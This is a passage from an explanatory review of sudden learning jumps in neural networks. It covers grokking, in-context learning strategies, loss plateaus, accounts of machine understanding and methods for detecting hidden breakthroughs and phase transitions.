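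Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) followed up with two-layer networks in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* and found that the final strategy was a hybrid. The network had memorized which label belonged to each character, but it could use this memory only if the label appeared somewhere in the prompt, even next to the wrong image. When the label was missing, accuracy was barely above chance.

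The two strategies compete, but the hybrid strategy also helps the prompt strategy form. Both use the second layer to find a label in the prompt and copy it to the output. Under the prompt strategy, the first layer connects each label with the image before it. It stops doing this under the hybrid strategy. A new network got stuck on a long plateau when trained on data that only the prompt strategy could solve. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer and output weights of a network that had ended up with the hybrid strategy.

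They reproduced the rise and fall with a small mathematical model, which adjusts four lists of numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, to reduce

$$\left(\lVert a^*b^*c^* - abc\rVert^2 + \mu\right)\lVert d^*b^*c^* - dbc\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert ad\rVert^2.$$

The stars mark target values, and each product multiplies every combination of entries from the lists. The prompt strategy depends on $a$, the hybrid strategy depends on $d$, and both depend on $b$ and $c$. Because $\mu$ is above zero, a perfect prompt strategy still leaves some loss, which only the hybrid strategy can remove. The last term penalizes keeping both $a$ and $d$. In the simulation, $d$ has 160 entries and the other lists have 20 each, so $d$ takes longer to learn. The prompt strategy forms first and then disappears as $d$ catches up.

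When $\mu$ is zero, the faster strategy stays. This suggested that the prompt strategy would survive in real networks if it worked as well as the hybrid one in the long run. Singh and colleagues made the prompt strategy easier by using the same image in the examples and the question, instead of two drawings of the same character. With this small change in the data, the prompt strategy persisted instead of fading, in both the small networks and the 12-layer ones.

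Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, analyse a simpler model in which a gate chooses between a prediction from the prompt and one from the weights. They derive conditions under which learning from the prompt appears and later disappears, and a full transformer behaved similarly on the same data. They also produced both kinds of prediction in a large language model by fine-tuning it (training it further) on different collections of prompts. This shows that training data can shift the balance between the two in a large model, but not that learning from the prompt appears and then disappears during its original training.

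### How to detect a switch

Changepoint analysis estimates when a series of scores starts to behave differently. A simple version splits the series at every possible place and measures how far the scores lie from the average of their own segment. For example, the squared distances of the scores 60, 62, 58, 61, 84, 86, 83 and 85 from their overall average add up to about 1,190. Splitting the series after the third score reduces this total to 455, and splitting it after the fourth reduces it to 14, so the change most likely came after the fourth. An extra segment nearly always improves the fit, so the improvement is evidence of a change only if it is larger than would be expected from chance.

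*Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps* (2017) combines this method with a few rules of thumb to find periods when a person may be inventing a new strategy. It treats a dip in performance as a sign of exploration, since people often get worse while they try something new, and a leap above the earlier trend as a sign that the new strategy works. A dip followed by a leap is better evidence of a new strategy than a leap alone, because steady practice would not explain the dip.

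A changepoint shows when performance changed but not why. The linear model that groks would show a steep rise in accuracy even though it uses one method throughout. Error patterns are better evidence of the method. In the dot task, a person who judges motion makes more mistakes when fewer dots move together, while a person who uses colour should do about equally well however many dots move together. If the gap between easy and hard trials closes when accuracy jumps, the person has probably switched from motion to colour.

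In the dot task, average response time fell from 972 to 819 milliseconds around the switch. The researchers had identified switchers by accuracy alone, so the faster responses were independent evidence of the switch. Response times can't provide this evidence for the networks in these experiments, which perform the same number of operations for every input.

The most direct test is a conflict trial, in which the two strategies lead to different answers. An example would be an orange cloud moving in the direction previously paired with purple. Singh and colleagues tested their two-layer networks this way by swapping the labels in the prompt. If training had paired character X with label 24 and character Y with 25, the prompt paired X with 25 and Y with 24. The network then had to label X, and an answer of 25 came from the prompt while 24 came from memory. The share of answers from the prompt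 rose early in training and later fell to zero.

### Strategies that run in parallel

Conflict trials are harder to interpret when a network has both strategies at once, as these networks did between about 3 million and 20 million training examples. A share of 50% could mean that the strategies are equally strong or that the network is guessing between the two labels. The researchers needed the separate tests of each strategy to tell these cases apart.

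A share of zero is ambiguous too. Suppose memory adds 3 to the score of label 24 and the prompt adds 2 to the score of label 25. The network picks 24 every time, as it would if it couldn't learn from the prompt at all. With new labels that aren't in memory, the same network would follow the prompt and answer correctly. The conflict trial shows which strategy is stronger but can miss a weaker one that is still intact. If memory's contribution stayed at 3, a small rise in the prompt's contribution from 2.9 to 3.1 could reverse every answer and look like a new ability had suddenly appeared.

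People also switch back and forth between strategies. In the arithmetic experiments, they often went back to calculating a problem they had already answered from memory, and they changed method two or three times per problem on average. When they changed more than once, about half of the trials fell between the first and last change, and a single changepoint would misdescribe that period.

Researchers can look inside a network for the change of strategy. Singh and colleagues combined layers saved at different stages of the same training run. When they froze the first layer at one stage, the network kept behaving roughly as it had at that stage, even though the second layer changed. When they used the final second layer throughout, the switch happened almost as before. The switch therefore took place in the first layer, although the two strategies overlapped in time and both used the second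 layer.

All these tests depend on the researcher thinking of the right strategies to compare. The 2023 experiments had one main test for the prompt strategy and one for pure recall, and gave only preliminary signs of a hybrid. The hybrid became clear in the smaller networks when the team added a test in which the right label appeared beside the wrong image.

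## What would count as understanding the structure of a task

A learner that picks up the colour rule in the dot task answers correctly for a reason that holds on every trial in the second half of the experiment. Whether it has understood the task depends on what "understanding" means, and much of the disagreement about jumps is about this word. Two groups of researchers have proposed accounts of understanding precise enough to apply to a network. Neither account concerns consciousness. People who understand something often feel things fall into place, but experiments on networks measure answers, weights and the effects of changing a network's internals, none of which is evidence about whether a network feels anything.

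### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea, shared by many philosophers, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect. Someone can know many facts about a subject without understanding it if they don't see what links those facts. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of connection and tie each to a structure that researchers can look for inside a language model.

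Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. The structure behind it is a feature, which is a direction in the space of a model's internal activity. A layer's activity is a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space, and the feature is more active the further the point lies along its direction. Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. This response alone could be a correlation, so they also tested the effect of changing the feature's activity. When they forced the feature to ten times its usual maximum, the model's answer to a question about its physical form was that it was the bridge.

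State-of-the-world understanding means connecting features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball, and tracking a changing situation. The main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. One move in Othello can flip many pieces, so the list doesn't directly show who holds which square. Researchers could still read the state of all 64 squares from the model's internal activity with nearly perfect accuracy. When they altered the internal record of a square, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

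Principled understanding connects facts through the rule that generates them. An example is the network that learned to add modulo 113 by rotation. Beckmann and Queloz argue that it meets the main conditions philosophers set for understanding why something is so. Its circuit relies on true facts of geometry, brings all the sums under one principle, replaces a long list of sums with something compact, and handles sums the network has never seen. They describe the late rise in accuracy as "a transition from rote memorization to principled understanding".

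The example fits the hierarchy awkwardly because Beckmann and Queloz present the tiers as building on one another, and this network has very little of the first tier. It receives each number only as one fixed symbol, so it has no different forms of 50 to connect. If it does have principled understanding, then a system can have such understanding with almost no concepts.

### Sound circuits among cruder ones

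Beckmann and Queloz warn that finding a circuit that does a task correctly doesn't settle how a language model gets its answers. Training leaves a model with many mechanisms for the same task, from stored text to general procedures, and these run in parallel with little central control. They compare the output to the verdict of a gigantic committee whose members vary drastically in expertise, so the experts can be outvoted. In work they cite on logical arguments, a model had a circuit that judged the form of an argument correctly, but mechanisms that respond to content outweighed it. The model was therefore less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises were absurd, such as "All apples are vegetations".

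Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, turn this warning into a set of requirements. A model understands what it is doing in a given case if it contains sound circuitry for the task, the case activates that circuitry, the model applies it correctly, and the circuitry controls the output. Circuitry is sound if its parts mirror the relations that matter in the task closely enough to give reliable answers. They distinguish the depth of a model's understanding (how accurate and general the circuitry is) from its hold (how reliably the model applies the circuitry and uses it to determine the output).

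This distinction is useful for interpreting jumps, because a score can rise when existing mechanisms merely gain a better hold on the output. Queloz and Beckmann cite Rai and colleagues (2025), who found that language models failed to balance parentheses because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Amplifying the reliable ones could raise accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%, although the models had learned nothing new. The jump in modular addition was partly of this kind, since the rotation circuit was mostly in place before the stored answers disappeared.

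High accuracy can also come from unsound circuitry. Eshuijs and colleagues (2025), as Queloz and Beckmann report, trained the language model GPT-2 to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. The model did this reliably, but it used the names of actors that happened to go with good or bad reviews in the training data. Swapping in a different actor's name often reversed the classification.

The two papers differ on how much crude mechanisms count against understanding. The 2025 paper contrasts models with people, who try to explain as much as possible with few principles, and treats the models' many heuristics as a reason to trust them less. The 2026 paper argues that several crude mechanisms can be sound together. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining one pathway that puts the sum near 92 with another that makes the last digit 5, which gives 95. (When the model is asked for its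 method, its answer describes carrying the one, as taught in school.) By the 2026 standard, the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues found in other models could count as understanding wherever the rules cover a problem without gaps.

### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) propose a more demanding standard in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. They use "emergence" as complex-systems researchers do. A system has emergent properties if its behaviour can be predicted from a short description in terms of large-scale quantities, without tracking its parts. For example, fluid dynamics uses quantities such as pressure and total mass to predict how water flows, without tracking individual molecules. In a language model, the equivalent of these quantities would be a small set of internal variables that predict the model's behaviour.

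A jump in the score is not part of this definition. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a computer program may not work until the programmer adds the last missing piece, and that the sudden improvement doesn't make its performance emergent. They list five signs of emergence, and at least some of them should be present:

- a new organisation that appears as the system grows,
- a rapid change, like a phase transition, that brings a new organisation with it,
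- compressed internal representations that the system makes use of,
- a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities,
- abilities from one task that also help with different tasks.

The rotation circuit seems to show the third and fourth, because five frequencies replace thousands of separate sums. But Krakauer and colleagues also say they would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had programmed it in, and this network trained only on modular addition. One can reply that the training data contained sums and their answers but no instruction to use circles.

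A system that meets this standard has an emergent capability, which Krakauer and colleagues distinguish from intelligence. For them, intelligence is doing "more with less", or solving a growing range of problems with a few ideas that are easy to modify and reuse. Their example is the inverse square law, which by analogy covers gravity, electrostatics and acoustics. They say a gifted mathematician is closer to a system for making analogies, usually with rather poor calculators, than to a vast collection of calculators. They conclude that language models show emergent capability at best, and consider the evidence even for that incomplete.

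The two groups also disagree about Othello-GPT. Beckmann and Queloz think the experiments that altered the model's internal representation of the board show that the model relies on it. Krakauer and colleagues call the causal evidence weak and cite a study that found many heuristics where others had seen a compact model of the board. Beckmann and Queloz accept that heuristics operate alongside the board representation, and that the model seems to rely on that representation less towards the end of a game. So part of the dispute is whether a model must rely entirely on a compact representation to count as understanding the structure of a task.

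### A changed modulus and a pocket calculator

Being able to add perfectly modulo 113 does not enable a network to add modulo 114. It has no symbol for 113, which can be both an input and an answer in the new task. If someone uses the network anyway, it gets the right answer whenever two numbers add up to 112 or less, because the sum is the same under both moduli. This covers 6,441 of the 12,996 entries in the new table, just under half. When two numbers it has symbols for add up to more than 112, its answer is always one step too far around the circle of 114 numbers. For 60 + 60, it gives 7 instead of 6.

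To switch from modulus 113 to 114, a person who understood the method would only have to change one number, because the modulus is the single symbol $p$ in the formula for the candidates' scores. The network has no separate part that stands for $p$. It stores a position for each number, and all of these positions are set for a circle with 113 places. At frequency 14, for example, the number 100 would have to move by about 39 degrees to be in the right place for modulus 114. Switching the network to 114 would require adjusting nearly all the positions and the later steps that use them.

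Beckmann and Queloz address this kind of limit with a distinction from psychology. Crystallized understanding is a grasp of a principle that training has fixed, while fluid understanding would mean finding a new principle on the spot for a new type of problem. The network has only the first, which they still count as understanding. Krakauer and colleagues would say that the network has a capability but lacks intelligence, because it can't easily adapt its rule to a new purpose.

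A pocket calculator uses a compact algorithm that gives the right answer to every sum that fits on its display, yet few people would say that it understands addition. Krakauer and colleagues use calculators to illustrate capability without intelligence, because a calculator can't draw analogies between the efficient methods engineers have built into it or turn one method into another.

Calculators are a harder case for Beckmann and Queloz, because a calculator seems to meet all the requirements of their 2026 paper. Its internal states correspond to digits, its operations follow the rules of arithmetic, and these operations determine what it displays. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that a calculator never discovered its algorithm, since they describe principled understanding as something a model arrives at during training. But then understanding would depend on a system's history. If an engineer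 copied the trained network's weights into a new machine, the copy would give the same answers by the same method without having discovered anything, and it would be strange to say that only the original understood.

It seems better to accept that a calculator has a very narrow kind of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann always tie understanding to a particular task and range of cases, and they want the concept mainly for deciding when to trust an answer. People do trust calculators with sums. But neither a calculator nor the modular network has any of the related abilities, such as recognising that a problem about shared taxi fares calls for addition. On this reading, the claim that the network came to understand addition modulo 113 is true but much weaker than it sounds.

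### Four conditions for a jump

Neither group offers a checklist for jumps, but their definitions imply which of four conditions they would consider necessary.

| Condition | Beckmann and Queloz on principled understanding | Queloz and Beckmann on understanding in general | Krakauer and colleagues on capability | Krakauer and colleagues on intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on new cases | Necessary | Necessary within a stated range | Necessary | Necessary |
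| Compact internal representation | Necessary | Not necessary | Necessary | Necessary |
| Causal use of that representation | Necessary | Necessary for whatever circuitry produces the answer | Necessary | Necessary |
| Transfer to altered versions of the task | Not necessary | Not necessary | One possible sign | Necessary |

The modular network meets the first three conditions and fails the last, at least when the modulus changes. An accuracy curve can provide evidence only about the first condition, and only if the new cases differ enough from the training data that a system could not answer them from memory or with a shortcut.

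**Compactness.** A short description can be wrong. Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, write that compression can produce "compact fictions", which exploit patterns that hold only under current conditions. They propose, on theoretical grounds, that such shortcuts need longer descriptions when conditions vary, because each change that breaks the pattern has to be described too. Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits and a motion rule takes 300. If every new setting in which colour misleads adds 20 bits of exceptions to the colour rule, the motion rule is shorter once there are more than ten such settings. Compactness is therefore better evidence of structure when the training data come from many different settings. In the second half of the dot task, colour never misled anyone, so a preference for short rules would have favoured the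 colour shortcut.

**Causal use.** Researchers can find a structure in a network that the network doesn't use for the task in question. The language model Llama-3.1-8B represents the months as points on a circle, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that it uses ordinary addition, not movement around the circle, to work out "six months after August". It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. The researchers checked this by transplanting part of the model's internal activity from one prompt into another. Activity from "6 + 8 =" could make the model answer a question about months with "February", and activity from the August question often made it answer a plain addition problem with 14 or, oddly, 114.

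**Transfer.** Feucht and colleagues traced the same model's addition step to 28 neurons in one layer, which it uses for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. For offsets of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of the questions about months, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours. Yet it could not do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24, even though counting weekdays is equivalent to arithmetic modulo 7. Anyone who claims that an ability transfers should therefore specify which changes to the task the model can handle.

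A weaker kind of transfer allows some retraining. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that a network learned expressions such as $2a+b$ in modular arithmetic sooner when it started with the number representations of a network that had already grokked addition. The researchers kept these representations frozen, so they must have been useful without any changes. This suggests that the first network had learned something about numbers that applies beyond addition, even though it couldn't have solved the new task without more training.

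Freeborn, in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), expects uneven transfer to be common. His "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis" is that networks can acquire real understanding whose parts each work locally but don't form a unified whole, so the networks generalise under some changes but not others. If so, we can infer little from a failed transfer test about what a network has learned elsewhere.

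A network can fail even when it has learned the right structure. Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on taxi routes through Manhattan. It nearly always predicted legal turns, but the street map they reconstructed from its routes contained impossible streets, and it did much worse when they forced it to take detours. They concluded that it was far from having learned the real map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the inside of a version of the model and found a highly accurate map of the city. On unfamiliar routes, the signal for the taxi's current position weakened, and interference from other intersections led to illegal turns.

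## What happens inside a network during the plateau

In the network that learned to add modulo 113, memorised answers hid the growth of the rotation circuit until researchers measured the restricted and excluded losses. Plateaus also occur when a network gets new examples at every training step and has nothing to memorise. If the network also makes gradual progress during these plateaus, something other than memorised answers must be hiding it.

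### A plateau with nothing to memorise

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained small transformers. In their main task, a one-layer transformer reads 16 numbers between 1 and 16, and has to copy the first number and then add each neighbouring pair modulo 17. If the sequence begins 5, 14, 9, the answer begins 5, 2, 6, because 5 + 14 is 19 and 14 + 9 is 23. The loss barely moved between steps 50 and 150, and then dropped sharply. This isn't grokking, because every training step used 256 new sequences, so training loss and held-out loss were almost identical.

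During the plateau, the network could already copy the first number, the easiest part of the task, but it repeated itself at most other positions. By about step 50, about 80% of its outputs were the same as the next one, compared with about 6% in correct answers. The network rarely repeated itself before training, so the first few training steps must have produced the repetition.

The network's internal activity also became repetitive. Its hidden state at each position is the list of numbers from which it computes the next token. The cosine of the angle between two hidden states measures how similar they are, and is 1 when they point in the same direction. The average cosine between output positions, excluding the first, rose to about 0.95. Such high similarity makes it hard for a network to give different answers at different positions.

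Networks learned partial solutions to other tasks too. When adding two numbers of up to four digits, the network first learned the final carry, or whether the sum begins with a 1. When rearranging a sequence according to instructions, it first produced the right items in the wrong order. Gopalani and Hu also tried running totals in which neighbouring answers are never equal, and there the network reused a few numbers throughout its output instead of repeating one number in a row. When the task was to repeat the first number 16 times, the loss had no noticeable plateau, which suggests that networks repeat themselves early on because repetition is easy to learn.

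### Setting the attention by hand

To solve the pair-adding task, the network has to attend to the two numbers that go into each answer. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention that falls on these inputs. It rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over the run. The rise was more gradual than the fall in loss, and it was already under way during the plateau.

The researchers then changed the attention directly to test whether it was slowing the network's learning. Multiplying the attention on the right inputs by 10 from the start of training made the network learn faster, and the average cosine similarity peaked at about 0.6 instead of 0.95. Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened the plateau and the period of repetition.

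In a stronger test, Gopalani and Hu copied the attention weights and the embeddings (the network's representations of its input tokens) from a trained network, froze them, and trained the remaining parts from scratch. The new network learned much faster and had no significant plateau. When they instead supplied the trained embeddings alone, or the trained layer of neurons after the attention, the plateau remained. So the other parts can learn quickly once attention gives them the right inputs. Zucchet and colleagues found a similar bottleneck in networks that learned invented facts. Neither this progress measure nor the restricted loss can be computed before someone knows the solution. Gopalani and Hu also leave open why attention learns so slowly.

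They looked for the same signs in real language models. They asked four Pythia models (14 million to 2.8 billion parameters) 100 school science questions and compared the hidden states behind the first eight tokens of each answer. The average cosine similarity between these states was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many answers repeated a single token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2, another openly available model, the average fell from about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest saved version, to about 0.43 at step 600.

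These checks show that language models go through the same early collapse. They provide little evidence about jumps on benchmarks, because the collapse ends long before a language model can do anything a benchmark would measure, and nobody altered the attention in these models to see what would change.

### From copying to completing a matrix

In an earlier experiment, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (*Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, 2024) could describe what the network did before and after the drop. They gave it 7 by 7 tables of numbers with about 30% hidden. Each row was a weighted sum of the same two underlying rows, so the visible numbers were usually enough to work out the hidden ones. With only one underlying row, for example, a table with the rows 2, 4, 6 and 1, 2, ? must have a 3 in the gap. The network again got new tables at every step, and its loss dropped suddenly around step 15,000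 of 50,000.

Before the drop, the network copied the visible entries and put zeros in the gaps. When the researchers filled the gaps with 0.44, it returned 0.44, and it also copied random tables with no pattern to complete. Its average squared error on hidden entries was 0.224. Always answering zero would give 2/9, or about 0.222, so the network had not learned to predict these entries. By the end of training, the error was about 0.013.

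The network also came to depend on attention. Before the drop, it performed just as well when the researchers forced its attention to spread evenly over the whole table. In the fully trained network, the same change raised the error on hidden entries to 0.218, almost back to the level of the plateau. Its attention mostly followed the row or column of the entry in question. The researchers couldn't write down the network's method as a formula, though Nanda and colleagues did so for addition. The network was more accurate than a standard algorithm for this problem, so its method was probably not just a copy of that algorithm.

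Part of the network improved gradually during the plateau. Between steps 1,000 and 14,000, the error on visible entries fell by a factor of about 27, but the total loss hardly changed because nearly all of it came from the hidden entries. The network arranged its representations of numbers by size and sign before the loss dropped, but its representations of positions began to group by column only afterwards. Transplanting the final attention weights into the network from step 4,000 didn't help it fill in the hidden entries. The gradual changes prepared for the new strategy but weren't an early version of it, so this jump looks more like a discovery than the one in modular addition does.

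### Jumps inside a smooth curve

A smooth loss curve can also conceal jumps if, as Michaud and colleagues hypothesize, a model learns many small skills at different times. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method for finding such jumps without deciding in advance which skills to look for. POLCA splits the loss by example and by the direction in which the weights move.

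The split by direction works like dividing a walk on a hillside into a northward part and an eastward part and asking how much height each one gained or lost. If $b$ is a direction in the space of weights, the change in the loss on example $x$ that comes from movement along $b$ is approximately

$$\langle b, \nabla L(x)\rangle \times \langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle,$$

which is the slope of the loss along $b$ multiplied by the distance the weights moved along $b$. (POLCA adds a small correction for curvature.) Suppose the weights move 0.2 along one direction, where the slope is −3, and 0.1 along another, where it is +4. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.6 and the second raises it by 0.4, but the ordinary loss curve only shows a fall of 0.2.

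Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a transformer with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers. They built a set of 50 directions by adding, every 200 steps, the direction in which the loss curved most sharply. Along each direction, they summed the changes in each output digit's loss over training and grouped the digits whose curves had similar shapes. They then checked whether any group consisted of digits that receive a carry, such as the tens digit of the answer to 128 + 315.

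| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carries in a group | Groups with a late bend |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss on each digit | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weights | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA with the most curved directions | 97% | 36% |

The ordinary loss separated units from tens and hundreds but didn't pick out carrying. In random sums, a carry reaches the tens digit 45% of the time and the hundreds digit almost 50% of the time, so a group with 51% carries is hardly better than chance. POLCA's best group was 97% carries and contained 74% of the relevant carries. Random directions also separated carries quite well, so separating them doesn't depend much on the choice of directions, although the late bends do depend on it.

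The researchers call these late bends hidden breakthroughs, a term that may be too strong. They locate a breakthrough at the point where a curve changes slope the most, and count it as hidden if, on average over the group, this point comes after step 1,000, when the overall loss has flattened out. Even a gently sloping curve has such a point. They had also discarded the directions along which the average loss rose, and then the individual digits whose loss rose along a remaining direction. Their graphs show steep changes for some groups, but the 36% counts late bends whether or not they are steep.

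In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, researchers found groups of predictions that shared a grammatical pattern, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some groups improved while others got worse, so the changes partly cancelled out. The method needs frequent snapshots of the weights and has so far only been used on small models.

### Two explanations of why the plateau ends

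Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, treat the plateau as a period when the network is stuck in a metastable state, a shallow dip in the loss separated by a ridge from a deeper valley. Training moves the weights downhill on the loss, which alone would keep the network in the dip. But the network trains on small random batches of examples, so the downhill direction varies slightly from batch to batch, and an unusual run of batches can carry the weights over the ridge.

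They studied a three-layer linear network with 170 weights, on data with two features to learn. Let $\eta$ be the strength of a feature, $s$ how much of it the network has learned, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty on squared weights. The feature's contribution to the loss, including the penalty, is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(s-\eta)^2 + \tfrac{3}{2}\beta s^{2/3}.$$

The second term climbs steeply near zero, so the first bit of learning raises the total loss. With $\eta = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the loss is 0.320 when the network has learned nothing. It rises to 0.333 at $s = 0.035$, then falls to 0.281 at $s = 0.48$.

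Ersoy and Wiesner deliberately trapped networks by training them with a penalty too strong for them to learn the weaker feature, then lowered the penalty to 0.32. Networks with ordinary random starting weights learned both features in about 10 epochs, whereas a trapped network learned the weaker one abruptly after about 5,500 epochs. According to the theory, the logarithm of the waiting time should grow in proportion to the batch size divided by the learning rate. They tested this at five learning rates, and a straight line explained 99% of the variation. In a version with only 25 training examples, the held-out error stayed well above the training error for about 1,500 epochs before it fell sharply, as in grokking.

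This shows that a trap can cause a plateau, but the networks that started with random weights didn't get trapped, and the researchers give escape times only for linear networks. The formula also fits the experiment poorly. At a penalty of 0.32, it gives a loss of 0.320 without the weaker feature and 0.340 with it, so the supposed trap would be the lower of the two minima.

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* explains the delay without traps or random batches. In its model, each input has one weak feature that always reveals the right class, along with many strong but irrelevant features. By chance, some irrelevant features correlate with the labels in the training data, and the model quickly uses them to fit those labels. It learns the useful feature much more slowly, because that feature is weak and its influence depends on the product of two weights that both start out small.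 Without weight decay, the share $\theta$ of the useful feature that the model has learned grows approximately as

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = 2\varepsilon q\,\theta(1-\theta),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the useful feature and $q$ is the part of the training labels that the irrelevant features can't fit. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $q = 0.1$, it takes about 2,300 units of time for $\theta$ to grow from 0.01 to 0.5. Accuracy lags behind even this slow growth. For 400 training examples and 360 irrelevant features, the formulas give roughly these values:

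| Share of the useful feature learned | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 63% |
| 0.8 | 91% |
| 0.9 | almost 100% |

The model has learned half of what it needs before accuracy gets far above the 50% expected from guessing. When there are almost as many irrelevant features as examples, accuracy can stay low even after the model has almost completely learned the useful feature, because leftover weights on the irrelevant features still cause wrong answers. The accuracy curves look similar in both cases, although late in the plateau only the second model has the useful feature. Too much weight decay prevents the jump.

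The two theories predict different amounts of variation in the delay between runs. The wait for a single rare event typically has a standard deviation about as large as its average, whereas a slow but steady process takes a similar time in each run. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, trained a small transformer on multiplication modulo 97 with eight random seeds. Held-out accuracy passed 95% between steps 4,200 and 5,900, with a standard deviation of about 10% of the average. Such regular timing is evidence against a wait for one lucky series of batches, though a long sequence of small barriers could also produce it.

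### A test for a true phase transition

Many researchers call grokking a phase transition, like the freezing of water. Physicists use a stricter test, which compares systems of different sizes. In a true transition, the change becomes sharper as the system grows, rather than staying gradual at every size, and the point where it happens settles at a fixed value.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied this test to modular addition. They used the modulus as the size of the system and kept the transformer the same throughout. For each modulus they varied the share of the addition table used for training, with 50 random seeds per setting. At the end of training they recorded

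$$m = \ln\frac{\text{variance in the five strongest directions}}{\text{variance in all other directions}},$$

calculated from the network's internal activity on held-out sums. A high value means that a few directions describe most of the activity, as one would expect from a network that places numbers on a few circles.

Across 13 prime moduli from 53 to 251, $m$ rose more steeply with training share when the modulus was larger. The next check used the Binder cumulant, which depends on how $m$ is spread across seeds. In a true transition, its curves for different moduli should all cross near the same point. They crossed at a training share of about 39%, and at about 42% in a finer experiment with six moduli up to 397.

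Bi and colleagues also measured how much $m$ varied between seeds. This variation peaks near the boundary. In a smooth change, the peak should stop growing once the system is large enough, but it kept growing with the modulus. In the finer experiment, a model in which the peak keeps growing beat one in which it levels off by 16.8 points on the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing models. A lead of 10 usually counts as strong evidence. However, the comparison included only one simple formula for levelling off, and the largest modulus was less than eight times the smallest.

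It is still unclear whether this transition is first-order or continuous. Both phases exist side by side at the boundary in a first-order transition, such as boiling, but not in a continuous one, such as a magnet losing its magnetism as it heats up. The Binder cumulant pointed towards a first-order transition at the two largest moduli, but the networks did not split into two groups, as they should if both phases were present.

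The test's main limitation as evidence about sudden discovery is that it varies the amount of training data rather than training time. It supports a sharp boundary between amounts of data that lead to an organised representation and amounts that don't. A network with enough data could still develop that representation gradually, and measurements of its final state wouldn't show this. Where the boundary falls also depends on the setup, since the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed generalised from 30% of its table.

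### Early warnings of a jump

If a plateau hides progress, a measure of that progress could give warning of the jump. Golwala proposes the inter/intra-class distance ratio (ILDR), which requires the right answers to some held-out examples but no knowledge of the algorithm the network will learn. It uses the activity in the second-to-last layer, where each held-out example corresponds to a point. For each possible answer, one finds the centre of all the points that share it. Then

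$$\text{ILDR} = \frac{\text{average squared distance between centres}}{\text{average squared distance of points from their own centre}}.$$

The ratio rises when examples with the same answer move closer together and examples with different answers move farther apart. Golwala treats it as a warning when it exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000, and considers the jump complete when held-out accuracy passes 95%.

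| Task | Step of the warning | Step at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 97 | 4,000 | 4,400 |
| Multiplication modulo 97 | 3,500 | 3,900 |
| Division modulo 97 | 6,200 | 9,100 |
| Combining two reorderings of five objects | 5,400 | 20,200 |

In all eight multiplication runs, the ILDR warning came before the jump, by 950 steps on average. A fall in the overall size of the weights, which others have proposed as a sign of grokking, came about 450 steps after the jump. On the reordering task, however, the fall in weight size came at step 7,600, also more than 12,000 steps before the jump, so ILDR's advantage there was small.

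Rising before accuracy reaches 95% is a fairly weak test of a warning signal. Accuracy has to pass through 20% and 50% first, so some of ILDR's lead may fall within a rise that is already visible. ILDR also uses held-out examples and their answers, so it could be a continuous measure of the same improvement that later appears in accuracy, much as the Brier score can improve before accuracy does. A stricter test would be whether ILDR rises before the held-out loss starts to fall.

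The warning doesn't indicate when the jump will come, because the lead ranged from 400 to 14,800 steps. Only runs that eventually generalise have a lead, so these figures don't measure how often ILDR gives a false alarm in networks that never generalise.

Golwala also changed the learning rate or weight decay as soon as the warning appeared, and reports that this could speed up or delay the jump. This result shows that the jump still depended on training conditions at that point. Showing that the moment of the warning is special would require making the same changes at other times during the plateau and finding that they have less effect.

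## Whether the new ability holds outside the training range

A warning signal such as ILDR can at best forecast that held-out accuracy will rise. It doesn't indicate which rule the network will follow afterwards, and often held-out accuracy doesn't either. Suppose two rules give different answers on a share $\delta$ of the cases in some distribution, and a test takes $n$ cases from it at random. The probability that the test contains no case on which the rules differ is

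$$(1-\delta)^n.$$

If a system that has learned the structure of a task and one that hasn't give different answers on one case in a thousand, a test of 1,000 random cases fails to distinguish them 37% of the time. If they give the same answer on every case, a longer test can't distinguish them either.

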